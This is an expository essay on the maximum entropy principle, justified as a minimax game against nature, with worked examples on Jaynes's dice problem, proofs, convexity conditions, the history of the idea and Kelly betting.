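# Maximum entropy as a game against nature, and the different ways of applying it

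## Choosing probabilities from partial information

The maximum entropy principle, or maxent, is a rule for choosing a probability distribution when the available information does not determine which one is right. The rule is to choose, from all the distributions that fit the information, the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed it in 1957, building on the information theory Claude Shannon published in 1948. Physicists, engineers and statisticians soon adopted it (Williamson, 2023, *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*) and still use it. There is less agreement on why anyone should follow it. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013, first published in 2000) offers one answer by treating the choice of a distribution as a move in a game against nature.

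In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, Jaynes asked what probability to give each face of a die on its next throw. The die has been thrown many times, and we are told only that the average score was 4.5, where a fair die would average about 3.5. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* repeats his wording, and van Enk's *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (2014) says that Jaynes invented the puzzle as a simple illustration of his procedure.

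An average over past throws depends on luck as well as on the die, so it is easier to begin with a version of the problem in which we know only that the die's expected score is 4.5. *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference* (Hunter, 2013) also uses this version.

### The distributions that fit

The *outcome space* is the list of things that can happen, here the faces 1 to 6. A *probability distribution* P gives each outcome x a number P(x), zero or greater, and the six numbers add up to 1. The *expected value* of a quantity is its average weighted by these probabilities. For the score of a fair die, it is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5. The *unknown distribution* is the die's true distribution, and a *constraint* is information that limits what this distribution could be.

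"The expected score is 4.5" is a weak constraint. A die satisfies it if it lands on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half, if it shows 6 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, or if it never shows 1 or 2 and shows the other four faces equally often. Mixing any two of these distributions in any proportion produces another with the same expected score, so infinitely many distributions satisfy the constraint. Together they form the *constraint set*. Within it, the probability of a six can be anything from 0 to 0.7 and the probability of a one anything from 0 to 0.3, and the laws of probability alone cannot narrow these ranges.

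In the general setting that Grünwald describes, one knows the expected values t₁, …, tₖ of some functions φ₁, …, φₖ of the outcome. Constraints of this kind can specify probabilities as well as average scores. For example, "a six has probability 0.3" means that the function equal to 1 when a six comes up and 0 otherwise has expected value 0.3.

Some information cannot be used in any such scheme. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, called information *testable* if, for any proposed distribution, there is a procedure that determines whether the distribution agrees with it. "The quantity is less than 6" is testable. His example of information that is not testable is that a certain Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might exceed 100. This may well be relevant if one respects Jones's judgment, but nobody knows how to check a distribution against it.

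### Loss and entropy

Suppose a forecaster announces a distribution Q before the throw and receives a penalty of −ln Q(x) if face x comes up. This penalty is called the *logarithmic loss*. This report uses natural logarithms throughout, so the unit is the nat. If a six comes up, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 1/6 has a loss of ln 6, or about 1.792 nats. The loss would be 0.693 nats for a probability of 0.5 and 4.605 nats for a probability of 0.01. If the forecaster gave the six a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite.

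The *entropy* of a distribution P is the expected logarithmic loss of a forecaster who announces P when P also governs the outcomes:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x),

where the sum runs over all outcomes and an outcome of probability zero contributes nothing. A fair coin has entropy ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a two-headed coin has none. On six outcomes the greatest possible entropy is ln 6, which only the fair die reaches.

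What if the forecaster announces the wrong distribution? *Relative entropy*, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra expected loss that results:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln (P(x)/Q(x)).

If a coin is fair and the forecaster announces 0.9 for heads, the expected loss is 1.204 nats, compared with 0.693 for announcing 0.5. The relative entropy is the difference, 0.511. If instead the coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the forecaster announces 0.5, the relative entropy is 0.368. The order of the two distributions therefore matters, so relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense. But it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. This is the *information inequality*, and it means that a forecaster who knows the true distribution can do no better on average than to announce it.

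One more definition is necessary, because the formula for entropy treats all outcomes on the list alike. A *reference measure* M gives each outcome a positive weight M(x) before any constraint comes in, and the entropy relative to M is

H_M(P) = Σ P(x) ln (M(x)/P(x)).

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary entropy. Suppose the list has only two entries, "six" and "not six", and there is no constraint. The entropy is greatest at probabilities of 1/2 each if the weights are equal, and at 1/6 and 5/6 if the weights are 1 and 5. The answer thus depends on how one lists and weights the outcomes, which is a serious difficulty in problems that have no natural list. Grünwald thinks a die has a natural list because its symmetry gives no reason to distinguish between the faces in advance, so one lists all six and weights them equally.

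If the weights add up to 1, the reference measure M is a probability distribution, and maximizing entropy relative to M is the same as minimizing the relative entropy D(P‖M). Similarly, for the die with its equal weights, H(P) equals ln 6 minus the relative entropy of P with respect to the fair die, so the distribution in the constraint set with the greatest entropy is also the closest to the fair die by this measure.

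### The rule, and its answer for the die

In a 1957 passage that Williamson quotes, Jaynes wrote that anyone who draws inferences from partial information has to adopt the distribution with "maximum entropy subject to whatever is known". Sometimes this distribution is obvious without calculation. Williamson gives the example of an experiment with four possible outcomes, the first of which has probability 0.1. Maximizing entropy divides the remaining 0.9 evenly, giving each of the other three outcomes probability 0.3.

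The answer for the die is less obvious, but there is only one. With finitely many outcomes and constraints on expected values, exactly one distribution has the maximum entropy, provided that some distribution satisfies the constraints. An equal mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than the average of their entropies. So if two distributions tied for the maximum, their equal mixture would also satisfy the constraints and would have more entropy than either.

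Calculus finds the winner. Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, a notebook that he has since expanded, sets out the standard derivation, which uses Lagrange multipliers. The task is to make −Σ p(x) ln p(x) as large as possible while the probabilities add up to 1 and the expected score stays at 4.5. Lagrange's method adds each of these conditions to the quantity to be maximized, with an unknown multiplier in front:

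−Σ p(x) ln p(x) + λ₀ (Σ p(x) − 1) + λ (Σ x p(x) − 4.5).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero, which gives

−ln p(x) − 1 + λ₀ + λx = 0, and so p(x) = e^(λ₀ − 1) · e^(λx).

The first factor is the same for every face and only makes the total come out at 1. Writing Z(λ) for the sum of e^(λx) over the six faces, one gets

p(x) = e^(λx) / Z(λ).

Entropy is strictly concave (it curves downwards in every direction), so this point, where the slope is zero, is the maximum.

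The same steps work for any number of constraints and any reference measure. The result is

p(x) = M(x) exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)) / Z(λ₁, …, λₖ),

with one multiplier for each constraint and Z again the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Distributions of this form, for fixed functions φ and varying multipliers, make up an *exponential family*. To find the multipliers, Jaynes used a convenient property of Z: the derivative of ln Z with respect to λᵢ is the expected value of φᵢ, so one sets each derivative equal to the known value tᵢ and solves. There is an exception for constraints that force some outcomes to have probability zero. If the expected score is 6, for instance, the die must always show a six, and the formula applies only to the outcomes that remain possible.

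The die has a single multiplier, λ, which can be found by trial and error. With λ = 0, all faces are equally probable and the expected score is 3.5. Raising λ shifts probability towards the high faces. The expected score is 4.33 at λ = 0.3 and 4.57 at λ = 0.4, and it reaches 4.5 when λ is about 0.371. Each face is then e^0.371, or about 1.449, times as probable as the face one lower. The table compares the resulting distribution with the earlier ones.

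| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Expected score | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 and 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.611 |
| Only 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.693 |
| Equal chances on 3 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.386 |
| Maxent | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 4.5 | 1.614 |
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 3.5 | 1.792 |

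The fair die violates the constraint. Every distribution that satisfies it has at least 0.178 nats less entropy than the fair die, and only the maxent distribution has a difference that small.

### "Maximally noncommittal"

Jaynes trusted the maxent distribution because he held that it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", and that using any other would assume information one does not have. The die example makes this plausible. Equal chances for 3, 4, 5 and 6 fit the expected score of 4.5, but choosing them assumes that ones and twos never occur, and the expected score is no evidence for that. Hunter's paper, from the 1980s, gives the reasoning in full. The distribution should satisfy the constraints and otherwise go beyond them as little as possible, so it should contain as little information as possible. Since higher entropy means less information, one should choose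 the distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies the constraints.

The problem with the argument is its use of the word "information". Hunter himself raised the concern that it confuses the everyday meaning with the mathematical one, and he cited information theorists who thought the two differ. Richard Hamming had pointed out that, by the mathematical definition, the book with the most information is one whose letters were picked at random, even though nobody would learn anything from it.

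Hunter replied that Hamming had confused two subjects a book can inform us about. From a random text we learn a lot about which letters occur in it, because each one is a surprise, but nothing about the world outside the book. "Information" means the same thing in both cases. Hunter also argued that the information gained from learning that two independent events have both happened should be the sum of the information gained from each. Given mild conditions such as continuity, only a logarithm turns the product of two probabilities into a sum, so the information in an event of probability p is −ln p, and entropy is its average.

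This seems a good answer to Hamming. It supports −ln p as a measure of how much one learns when something happens. But the rule also needs the premise that a person with partial information should adopt the distribution under which they would expect to learn the most from the next throw. That premise does not follow from the additivity of information. The gap matters because Hunter thought this informal argument was the best available, better than others' derivations from axioms.

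It is also unclear in what sense adopting the maxent distribution avoids commitment. Someone who adopts it for a die with an expected score of 4.5 holds that a six is more than six times as probable as a one. But a die that shows 5 seven times in eight, and otherwise 1, has the same expected score and never shows a six. A noncommittal person might report only that the probability of a six is between 0 and 0.7. Maxent is at most the least committal way to choose a single distribution, and it is fair to ask why anyone should choose one.

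Shalizi writes more bluntly that, as a general method of statistical inference, "max-ent sucks". One reason he gives is that the method yields only exponential families, while many distributions that statisticians meet in practice do not belong to one. He also finds no basis in logic or probability theory for setting expected values equal to observed averages. He attributes maxent's successes to its being a shortcut to exact calculations about large samples. These objections apply to maxent as a universal rule of inference, and they do not settle whether someone who actually knows an expected value and must announce a single distribution has a good reason to announce the maximum entropy one.

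In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes concluded that maxent reliably predicts only those quantities for which its distribution has a sharp peak. His example was an impurity atom that can occupy any of a row of sites in a crystal. X-ray experiments had found an average of 0.3 for the cosine of a certain angle that depends on the site. From this average, maxent gave an exponential distribution over the sites, with a multiplier of about 0.63. Jaynes used the distribution to estimate the squared sine of the angle, which affects the chance that the atom reflects a neutron. He got 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and concluded that no accurate estimate was possible. If the average cosine had been 0.95, the estimate would have been 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12. But he calculated these standard deviations from the maxent distribution itself, so they are only as reliable as that distribution.

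Grünwald justifies choosing the maxent distribution over the others that fit on the grounds that a forecaster who announces it has the smallest worst-case expected logarithmic loss over the constraint set. This justification comes from one particular game and need not carry over to other predictions, and Grünwald suggests thinking of the distribution as "wrong yet useful". For example, someone who will receive ten euros for every spot on the next throw can expect 45 euros under any distribution in the constraint set, so the maxent figure is certain to be right. But for someone betting on a six, the maxent probability of 0.347 may be far off, because the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.7.

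## The prediction game and the proof that maximum entropy is the safest choice

We have to specify which cases count and what the forecaster may do about them before we can say that a forecast has the smallest worst-case expected loss. Grünwald does this with a game between two players, the forecaster and Nature, where "Nature" is a name for whatever determines the die's true distribution.

Nature picks a distribution P from the constraint set C, which for the die contains every distribution with an expected score of 4.5. The forecaster knows C but not P, and announces a distribution Q. Any distribution will do, including one that violates the constraint. Then a face x comes up with probability P(x), and the forecaster pays Nature −ln Q(x). Before the throw, the forecaster's expected loss is

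L(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x).

Whatever the forecaster loses, Nature gains, so this is a *zero-sum game*. Treating Nature as a hostile opponent is a way to work out the largest average loss a forecast could lead to. It doesn't require believing that Nature is actually hostile, and *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) assumes that Nature takes no account of what the forecaster does. Whether it is rational to choose forecasts by their largest average loss is a separate question.

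The table shows the expected loss of four forecasts against four of the dice Nature could choose. The linear forecast is a plausible alternative to maxent. Its probabilities rise in equal steps from a one to a six (0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252, 0.310) and also give an expected score of 4.5.

| Forecast | Die shows only 1 and 6 | Die shows only 4 and 5 | Equal chances on 3 to 6 | Maxent die | Worst case in C |
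|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 |
| Equal chances on 3 to 6 | infinite | 1.386 | 1.386 | infinite | infinite |
| Linear | 1.942 | 1.505 | 1.541 | 1.635 | 1.942 |
| Maxent | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 |
| The die's true distribution | 0.611 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.614 | |

The last column covers all the dice in C, not only the four in the table. The last row gives each die's entropy, which is the loss of someone who knows the die and announces its true distribution. The forecaster wants the row with the smallest number in the last column, and Nature wants the column with the largest number in the last row. Both numbers are 1.614. By the theorem, this still holds when the table includes every forecast and every die in C.

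### Why the order of moves could matter

Suppose first that Nature has to move first and the forecaster sees P before announcing anything. The forecaster's best reply is to announce P, at an expected loss of H(P). Nature therefore does best to pick the distribution in C with the greatest entropy, and the expected loss is then the *maximin* value of the game:

max over P in C of (min over Q of L(P, Q)) = max over P in C of H(P).

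If the forecaster has to move first, Nature sees Q and picks whichever P in C makes it most expensive. The forecaster should then announce the Q for which this greatest expense is smallest. That gives the *minimax* value:

min over Q of (max over P in C of L(P, Q)).

The maxent distribution solves Nature's problem by definition. But the advice is for the forecaster, who does not see P and has to solve the second problem. To recommend maxent to the forecaster, we have to show that the two problems have the same solution.

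The easy half of the proof is that the maximin value is never greater than the minimax value. As Frongillo (2025) notes in *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, moving second in a zero-sum game is never a disadvantage. For any P₀ in C and any Q₀, the smallest possible loss against P₀ is at most L(P₀, Q₀), which is at most the largest loss Q₀ can incur.

The order of moves can make a difference, though. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who sees the other's move first wins every time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the difference disappears if both players may choose their moves at random, with any probabilities they like, from finite lists. Grünwald points out that this theorem does not directly cover the prediction game. Nature's moves are the faces of the die, and it may use only the probabilities in C. The logarithmic loss also has no upper limit, which rules out some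 of the standard minimax theorems.

### The proof

For constraints on expected values there is a short proof, which Grünwald and Dawid set out in full. It begins with the information inequality: L(P, Q) is at least H(P), and equals it only if Q = P. This follows from the fact that ln t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, and equal to it only at t = 1. Putting t = Q(x)/P(x) and averaging over the outcomes that P allows gives

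Σ P(x) ln (Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ Σ P(x) (Q(x)/P(x) − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

The left-hand side is H(P) − L(P, Q), so the inequality follows. This step depends on the logarithmic loss but not on the constraints.

The constraints come in with the second step. Let P\* be the distribution in C that has the exponential form found with Lagrange's method, for outcomes of equal weight. A forecaster who announces P\* pays the following amount if x comes up:

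−ln P\*(x) = ln Z − λ₁φ₁(x) − … − λₖφₖ(x).

To get the expected loss, one averages this over the true distribution P. The first term is a constant, and the others need only the expected values of the functions φ₁, …, φₖ. But the constraints fix exactly those expected values, at t₁, …, tₖ. So for every P in C,

L(P, P\*) = ln Z − λ₁t₁ − … − λₖtₖ.

Nothing on the right depends on P. The forecaster's expected loss is the same whichever distribution in C is the true one, and this is what it means for P\* to be an *equalizer*. Since P\* itself belongs to C, one can find the constant by putting P = P\*, and it is H(P\*). (Outcomes that the constraints rule out, to which the exponential formula does not apply, do no harm here, because no distribution in C gives them any weight.)

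The remaining claims follow quickly. For any P in C, the information inequality and the equalizer property give

H(P) ≤ L(P, P\*) = H(P\*),

so P\* is the maxent distribution. This confirms the result of Lagrange's method without using calculus.

What about the forecaster? Whatever Q the forecaster announces, P\* is among the distributions that Nature could have picked, so the worst case is at least as bad as that one:

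max over P in C of L(P, Q) ≥ L(P\*, Q) ≥ H(P\*).

This is a lower bound on any forecaster's worst-case expected loss. It follows from the information inequality and the fact that P\* is in C. By the equalizer property, a forecaster who announces P\* has expected loss H(P\*) against every P in C, which gives an upper bound equal to the lower bound. So no forecast has a smaller worst-case expected loss than P\*. Every other forecast has a larger one, because the last inequality in the lower bound is strict unless Q = P\*.

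It follows that the minimax and maximin values are both H(P\*), and that the order of moves makes no difference. Grünwald and Dawid describe the pair of moves in which both players choose P\* as a *saddle-point*:

L(P, P\*) ≤ L(P\*, P\*) ≤ L(P\*, Q) for every P in C and every Q.

Nature cannot raise the forecaster's loss by switching to another distribution in C, and the forecaster cannot lower it by switching to another forecast.

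The same argument works with a reference measure M. The forecaster's loss becomes −ln (Q(x)/M(x)), and the maxent distribution is M(x) times an exponential, so M cancels from the loss when Q is the maxent distribution.

The proof did not assume that the forecaster must choose from C, the set of distributions that fit the information. That assumption would have built in part of the conclusion. When the constraints are on expected values, no distribution outside C protects better against everything inside it than the best choice within C. Grünwald and Dawid stress that they derived the fact that the safest forecast belongs to C and did not impose it as a restriction.

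### What the die costs

For an expected score of 4.5, the multiplier λ is 0.371 and ln Z is 3.283. The maxent forecaster therefore loses 3.283 − 0.371x nats when the die shows x. The losses for scores of one to six are 2.912, 2.541, 2.170, 1.799, 1.428 and 1.057. Because the loss is linear in x, the expected loss depends only on the expected score. If the die shows 4 half the time and 5 the other half, the expected loss is (1.799 + 1.428)/2, or 1.614. If it shows 1 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3 × 2.912 + 0.7 × 1.057, also 1.614.

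Because of the same straight line, the maxent forecaster's average loss is exactly 1.614 nats per throw over any sequence of throws whose average score is exactly 4.5, whatever the proportions of the faces. Forecasters who mistakenly believe in the maxent distribution will therefore still predict their own average loss correctly.

For the linear forecast the exact probability of a one is 1/42, and that of a six is 13/42. The losses are ln 42, or 3.738, and ln (42/13), or 1.173. Against the die that shows only ones and sixes, the expected loss is

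0.3 × 3.738 + 0.7 × 1.173 = 1.942.

The die that shows only 1 and 6 is the worst case for the linear forecast. The forecast's losses lie on a curve that gets steeper towards the low faces, so if the expected score stays at 4.5, moving probability outwards to 1 and 6 always raises the average loss, and moving it inwards lowers it. Against the die that shows only 4 and 5, the linear forecast's average loss is 1.505 nats, which is less than maxent's. Maxent is therefore the safest forecast, but not the best one against every die.

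The linear forecast's guarantee is surprisingly poor, even though its probability for each face is within 0.04 of the maxent forecast's. A forecaster who ignored the constraint and announced the fair die would never lose more than 1.792 nats, which is better than the linear forecast's worst case. Most of the extra loss comes from the probability of a one, which is 0.024 in the linear forecast and 0.054 under maxent. The logarithmic loss is very high when an outcome with a low forecast probability occurs, and the constraint allows a die that shows a one three times in ten.

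The fair die forecast also shows why the proof needs P\* to belong to C. Its loss is ln 6 on every throw, so it is an equalizer too, but it is not the minimax choice. Every distribution proportional to e^(λx) is an equalizer here, with a guaranteed expected loss of ln Z(λ) − 4.5λ. This is 1.792 at λ = 0, 1.620 at λ = 0.3 and 1.615 at λ = 0.4. The minimum is at the λ for which the distribution has an expected score of 4.5, because the slope of ln Z(λ) is that distribution's expected score. This gives another route to maxent, which Topsøe (1979) took in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*. He looked for forecasts whose expected loss does not depend on the unknown distribution, and this led him to the exponential family.

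### A coin with a chance of 0.1 or 0.95

Not all information takes the form of an expected value. Grünwald considers a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.95, with nothing known about which. The constraint set contains only these two distributions, with entropies of 0.325 and 0.199 nats, so the usual maximum entropy rule selects 0.1.

Grünwald calls this "a dangerous guess". If the true chance is 0.95, a forecaster who has announced 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.95 × 2.303 + 0.05 × 0.105, or 2.193 nats. Announcing 0.5 gives an expected loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whichever chance is true. No other announcement guarantees a lower expected loss, because going below 0.5 raises it if the chance is 0.95, and going above raises it if the chance is 0.1. The maximin value is 0.325 and the minimax value is 0.693, so the order of moves matters a great deal.

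The forecaster's freedom to announce a probability outside the constraint set also matters here. Someone who had to announce either 0.1 or 0.95 could not guarantee an expected loss below 2.193 nats. The safest forecast is 0.5, which the forecaster knows is not the coin's true probability.

The proof fails at the equalizer step because neither distribution in the two-member set has the same expected loss against both members. The set is not *convex*, because a convex set contains every mixture of its members and this one contains none of the chances between 0.1 and 0.95. Adding all the mixtures produces the *convex hull*, which here is every chance of heads from 0.1 to 0.95. Grünwald notes that the maxent distribution in the hull gives heads a chance of 0.5, the same as the minimax choice.

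The hull gives the right answer because adding mixtures raises the maximin value to the minimax value, which stays the same. The expected loss L(P, Q) is linear in P, so the loss against a mixture is a weighted average of the losses against its ingredients and cannot exceed the larger of them. Adding mixtures therefore leaves every forecast's worst-case loss unchanged. But entropy is concave, so a mixture can have more entropy than either ingredient, which can raise the maximin value. If Nature could pick the 0.1 coin with probability 9/17 and the 0.95 coin with probability 8/17, the overall chance of heads would be 0.5 and the entropy 0.693.

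Grünwald suspects that the minimax rule gives preferable results where the two rules disagree, and for a single toss this seems right. But its answer is 0.5 for any pair of chances on either side of one half, so "0.1 or 0.95" leads to the same forecast as "0.49 or 0.51", or as no information at all. The game also consists of a single announcement, whereas a forecaster who had seen the results of twenty tosses would usually know which of Grünwald's coins it was and should no longer announce 0.5.

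### How far the theorem reaches

Convexity is enough for the theorem even without constraints on expected values. Topsøe proved this for every convex set whose entropies have a finite upper limit. When the set contains a maxent distribution P\*, a simplified version of his argument runs as follows. Take any other P in the set and mix a small fraction ε of it into P\*. The mixture is in the set too, so it cannot have more entropy than P\*. But as ε increases from zero, the entropy of the mixture begins to change at the rate

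L(P, P\*) − H(P\*).

If this were positive, some mixture of P and P\* would have more entropy than P\*, which is impossible because P\* has the maximum entropy in the set. So L(P, P\*) is at most H(P\*) for every P in the set. Under the equalizer property, the expected loss from announcing P\* was always equal to H(P\*), but here it can also be lower. The upper bound still holds, and so does the lower bound, because its proof doesn't depend on the form of the constraints.

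For example, suppose we know only that the die's expected score is at least 4.5. The maxent distribution is the same as before, and so is the forecaster's loss of 3.283 − 0.371x nats when the die shows x. The average loss is 1.428 nats for a die with an expected score of 5, and at most 1.614 nats for any die that satisfies the constraint.

A set that is not convex causes trouble only when its convex hull contains a distribution with higher entropy than any in the set. If the coin's chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.2, for example, the maxent rule picks 0.2, which is also the maxent distribution over the hull. Announcing 0.2 gives an expected loss of 0.500 nats if the chance is 0.2 and 0.362 if it is 0.1, and no other announcement guarantees an expected loss below 0.500.

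A different complication can arise when there are infinitely many outcomes. Topsøe discusses an example, due to Roman Ingarden and Kazimierz Urbanik, in which outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the constraint fixes the expected value of ln (i + 2) + 3 ln ln (i + 2), where i is the number of the outcome. Distributions of the exponential form exist only up to an expected value of about 2.99. If the constraint sets a higher value, the entropies of the distributions in C come as close as one likes to an upper limit, but none reaches it, so maxent selects no distribution. The forecaster still has a unique safest choice, the distribution of the exponential form with an expected value of about 2.99, which violates the constraint. C is convex and the game has a value, but the forecaster can secure that value only by choosing a distribution outside C. This cannot happen when the number of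 outcomes is finite, as Grünwald assumes.

### Who thought of it

The game was more than twenty years old when Grünwald's 2000 paper presented it as a novel justification of maxent. Topsøe (2014), in *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications*, says that he and E. Pfaffelhuber came up with it independently. Pfaffelhuber's paper appeared in 1977 and Topsøe's in 1979. Later writers often overlooked both, and Topsøe says he did not learn of Pfaffelhuber's until about 1999.

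In Topsøe's 1979 version, an observer wants to record the states of a physical system in a code that is as short as possible on average. Nature chooses a distribution consistent with how the system was prepared, and the observer may use any code. An efficient code gives an outcome of probability p a length of about −log p, so choosing a code amounts to announcing a distribution, and the average code length is the expected logarithmic loss. Topsøe called the equalizers *cost-stable* codes. Several of his results on maximizing entropy resembled earlier ones by Imre Csiszár, and he thought the game was the main novelty of his paper.

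Peter Doyle came to the idea in May 1982, apparently without knowing of either predecessor. *Why maximize entropy?* (Doyle 1982) describes "a game we play with God". God announces the constraints, we pick a distribution that satisfies them, and then God picks the true distribution, which must satisfy them too. A disinterested party draws an outcome from God's distribution, and we receive the logarithm of the ratio of our probability for that outcome to its starting probability. For the die, whose six faces start with equal probabilities, this payment is ln 6 minus the logarithmic loss, so the maxent forecaster can expect to gain 0.178 nats per throw. Doyle noticed that this expected gain did not depend on God's choice, and based his proof on that.

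At first he required the player to choose from the same set as God. Two days later, after a conversation with Roger Rosenkrantz, he added a note that there was no reason for this restriction. He also asked which sets of distributions his result held for, and guessed that they might have to be convex in some sense. Topsøe had answered that question three years earlier.

Peter Walley discussed the minimax reading in a 1991 book. Grünwald took it up in his doctoral thesis, *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Reasoning under Uncertainty* (1998), where he already distinguished "safe" from "risky" versions of maxent, the distinction that the 2000 paper develops. Grünwald and Dawid credit the thesis with the observation that the minimax equality is especially easy to prove for expected-value constraints. They trace the game itself back at least to Topsøe and remark that it had attracted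 little attention. Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, likewise attributes the game to "Topsøe and others".

The idea is no longer obscure. In *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, Wu and Farnia (2026) extend it from probability distributions to matrices whose eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1. The entropy of such a matrix is the ordinary entropy of its eigenvalues. They use the result to fill in missing entries in tables of similarities between data points. Their proof also requires Nature's set to be convex. Jaynes seems never to have responded to the game. Topsøe hoped to discuss it with him at a 1993 conference in Paris, but Jaynes was too ill to take part.

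### Was the game rigged?

Doyle worried that he might have made up the game to get the answer he wanted. "Any point is the location of the maximum of some function", he wrote, so finding a game in which a favoured distribution comes out best is no achievement. By the time he finished writing, he was much more confident that his result had real content, though he did not say exactly why.

He has good reason to be confident. The same rules yield the maxent distribution for every convex constraint set, whereas someone rigging the game would have to know the answer in advance and fit the rules to it. The rules also don't mention entropy. The two-coin example shows that the claim could have been false, because under the same rules but with a different kind of information, the safest forecast is not the one with the greatest entropy.

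Part of the worry remains, because the choice of penalty determines which quantity Nature will maximize. Entropy is an expected logarithmic loss, so choosing that loss means Nature will maximize entropy. Grünwald and Dawid show that other losses have their own entropies, and that under fairly general conditions, maximizing the entropy for a given loss leads to the safest decision for that loss. For example, with the quadratic penalty known as the Brier score, the safest forecast for the die is the linear one.

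## Logarithmic loss, and what changes under other losses

If the penalty determines which entropy Nature maximizes, the case for maxent depends on whether anyone really faces a logarithmic penalty. Grünwald and Dawid give two examples, data compression and a kind of repeated betting that Kelly (1956) analysed in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Other activities have different losses, which change the safest choice.

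### Betting with reinvested winnings

Suppose a casino offers odds of 6 for 1 on every face of the die. A ticket costs one euro and pays six if its face comes up, including the euro staked. For a fair die, these odds would favour neither side. A bettor spends a starting capital K entirely on tickets, a fraction Q(x) on each face x. (The bettor can still be cautious, because money spread equally over the six faces comes back whatever happens.) When x comes up, the capital changes by a factor of 6Q(x), and the bettor stakes all of it again in the same proportions. After n throws it is

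Kₙ = K × 6Q(x₁) × 6Q(x₂) × … × 6Q(xₙ).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the average growth per round:

(1/n) ln (Kₙ/K) = ln 6 + (1/n) Σ ln Q(xᵢ).

If the throws are independent and all follow the same distribution P, the law of large numbers applies to the sum on the right. With probability one, the average growth approaches

ln 6 − L(P, Q),

which is the *growth rate*. The stakes have taken the place of the forecast in the prediction game. A bettor who knows only that P is in C, and wants the largest guaranteed growth rate, needs the Q with the smallest worst-case expected logarithmic loss. That is the maxent distribution, and Grünwald relies mainly on this reading of the game.

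For the die with an expected score of 4.5, the guaranteed growth rate is 1.792 − 1.614, or about 0.178 nats a round. Staking the maxent probabilities multiplies the capital by 0.326 when a one comes up, and by 0.473, 0.685, 0.993, 1.439 and 2.085 for two through six. If the die shows 4 and 5 equally often, the typical factor per round is the square root of 0.993 × 1.439, which is 1.195. If it shows 1 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7, the typical factor is 0.326^0.3 × 2.085^0.7, which is also 1.195. The capital grows by about 19.5% a round in the long run, whichever die in C the casino uses. A bettor who staked the linear forecast's probabilities instead would lose about 14% a round against the die with only ones and sixes.

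Someone who knew the die would divide their stakes among the faces in proportion to the true probabilities and earn ln 6 − H(P) nats a round. Iyengar and Cover (2000), in *Growth Optimal Investment in Horse Race Markets with Costs*, describe this as a duality that Kelly discovered, in which the best growth rate and the entropy sum to a constant. The die with only ones and sixes would earn such a bettor 1.181 nats a round, so a bettor who doesn't know the die can earn much less, even with the safest stakes.

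Kelly's reason for judging bets by the logarithm of the capital, rather than the capital itself, was that logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He wrote that the reason had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. Suppose the die has the maxent distribution and a bettor puts everything on six each time. After ten rounds, the expected capital is about 1,550 times the original, but the chance of having any money left is about 1 in 39,000. Between two bettors with fixed proportions, the one with the higher growth rate eventually gets ahead and stays ahead, with probability one.

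The word "eventually" matters because, as Kelly conceded, if betting stopped after a set number of rounds, the best strategy would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke. Economists have pressed this point, and *Universal Portfolios* cites Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton for a defence of utility theory against the growth-rate approach.

Repeated betting justifies the logarithm, but it also makes maxent less necessary because the bettor can learn from past throws. Kelly compared only gamblers who never change their proportions in response to past results. Iyengar and Cover describe a later scheme of Cover's that adjusts the stakes as results come in and in the long run grows as fast as the best fixed proportions chosen with hindsight. Its long-run growth rate is 1.181 nats against the die with only ones and sixes, 0.178 against the maxent die, and more than 0.178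 against every other die in C. No bettor can guarantee more than 0.178, because the true die may be the maxent one.

Maxent stakes therefore suit a bettor who has no chance to learn. For example, if the casino used a different die for each throw, all with an expected score of 4.5, the maxent stakes would still earn 0.178 nats a round because they are an equalizer.

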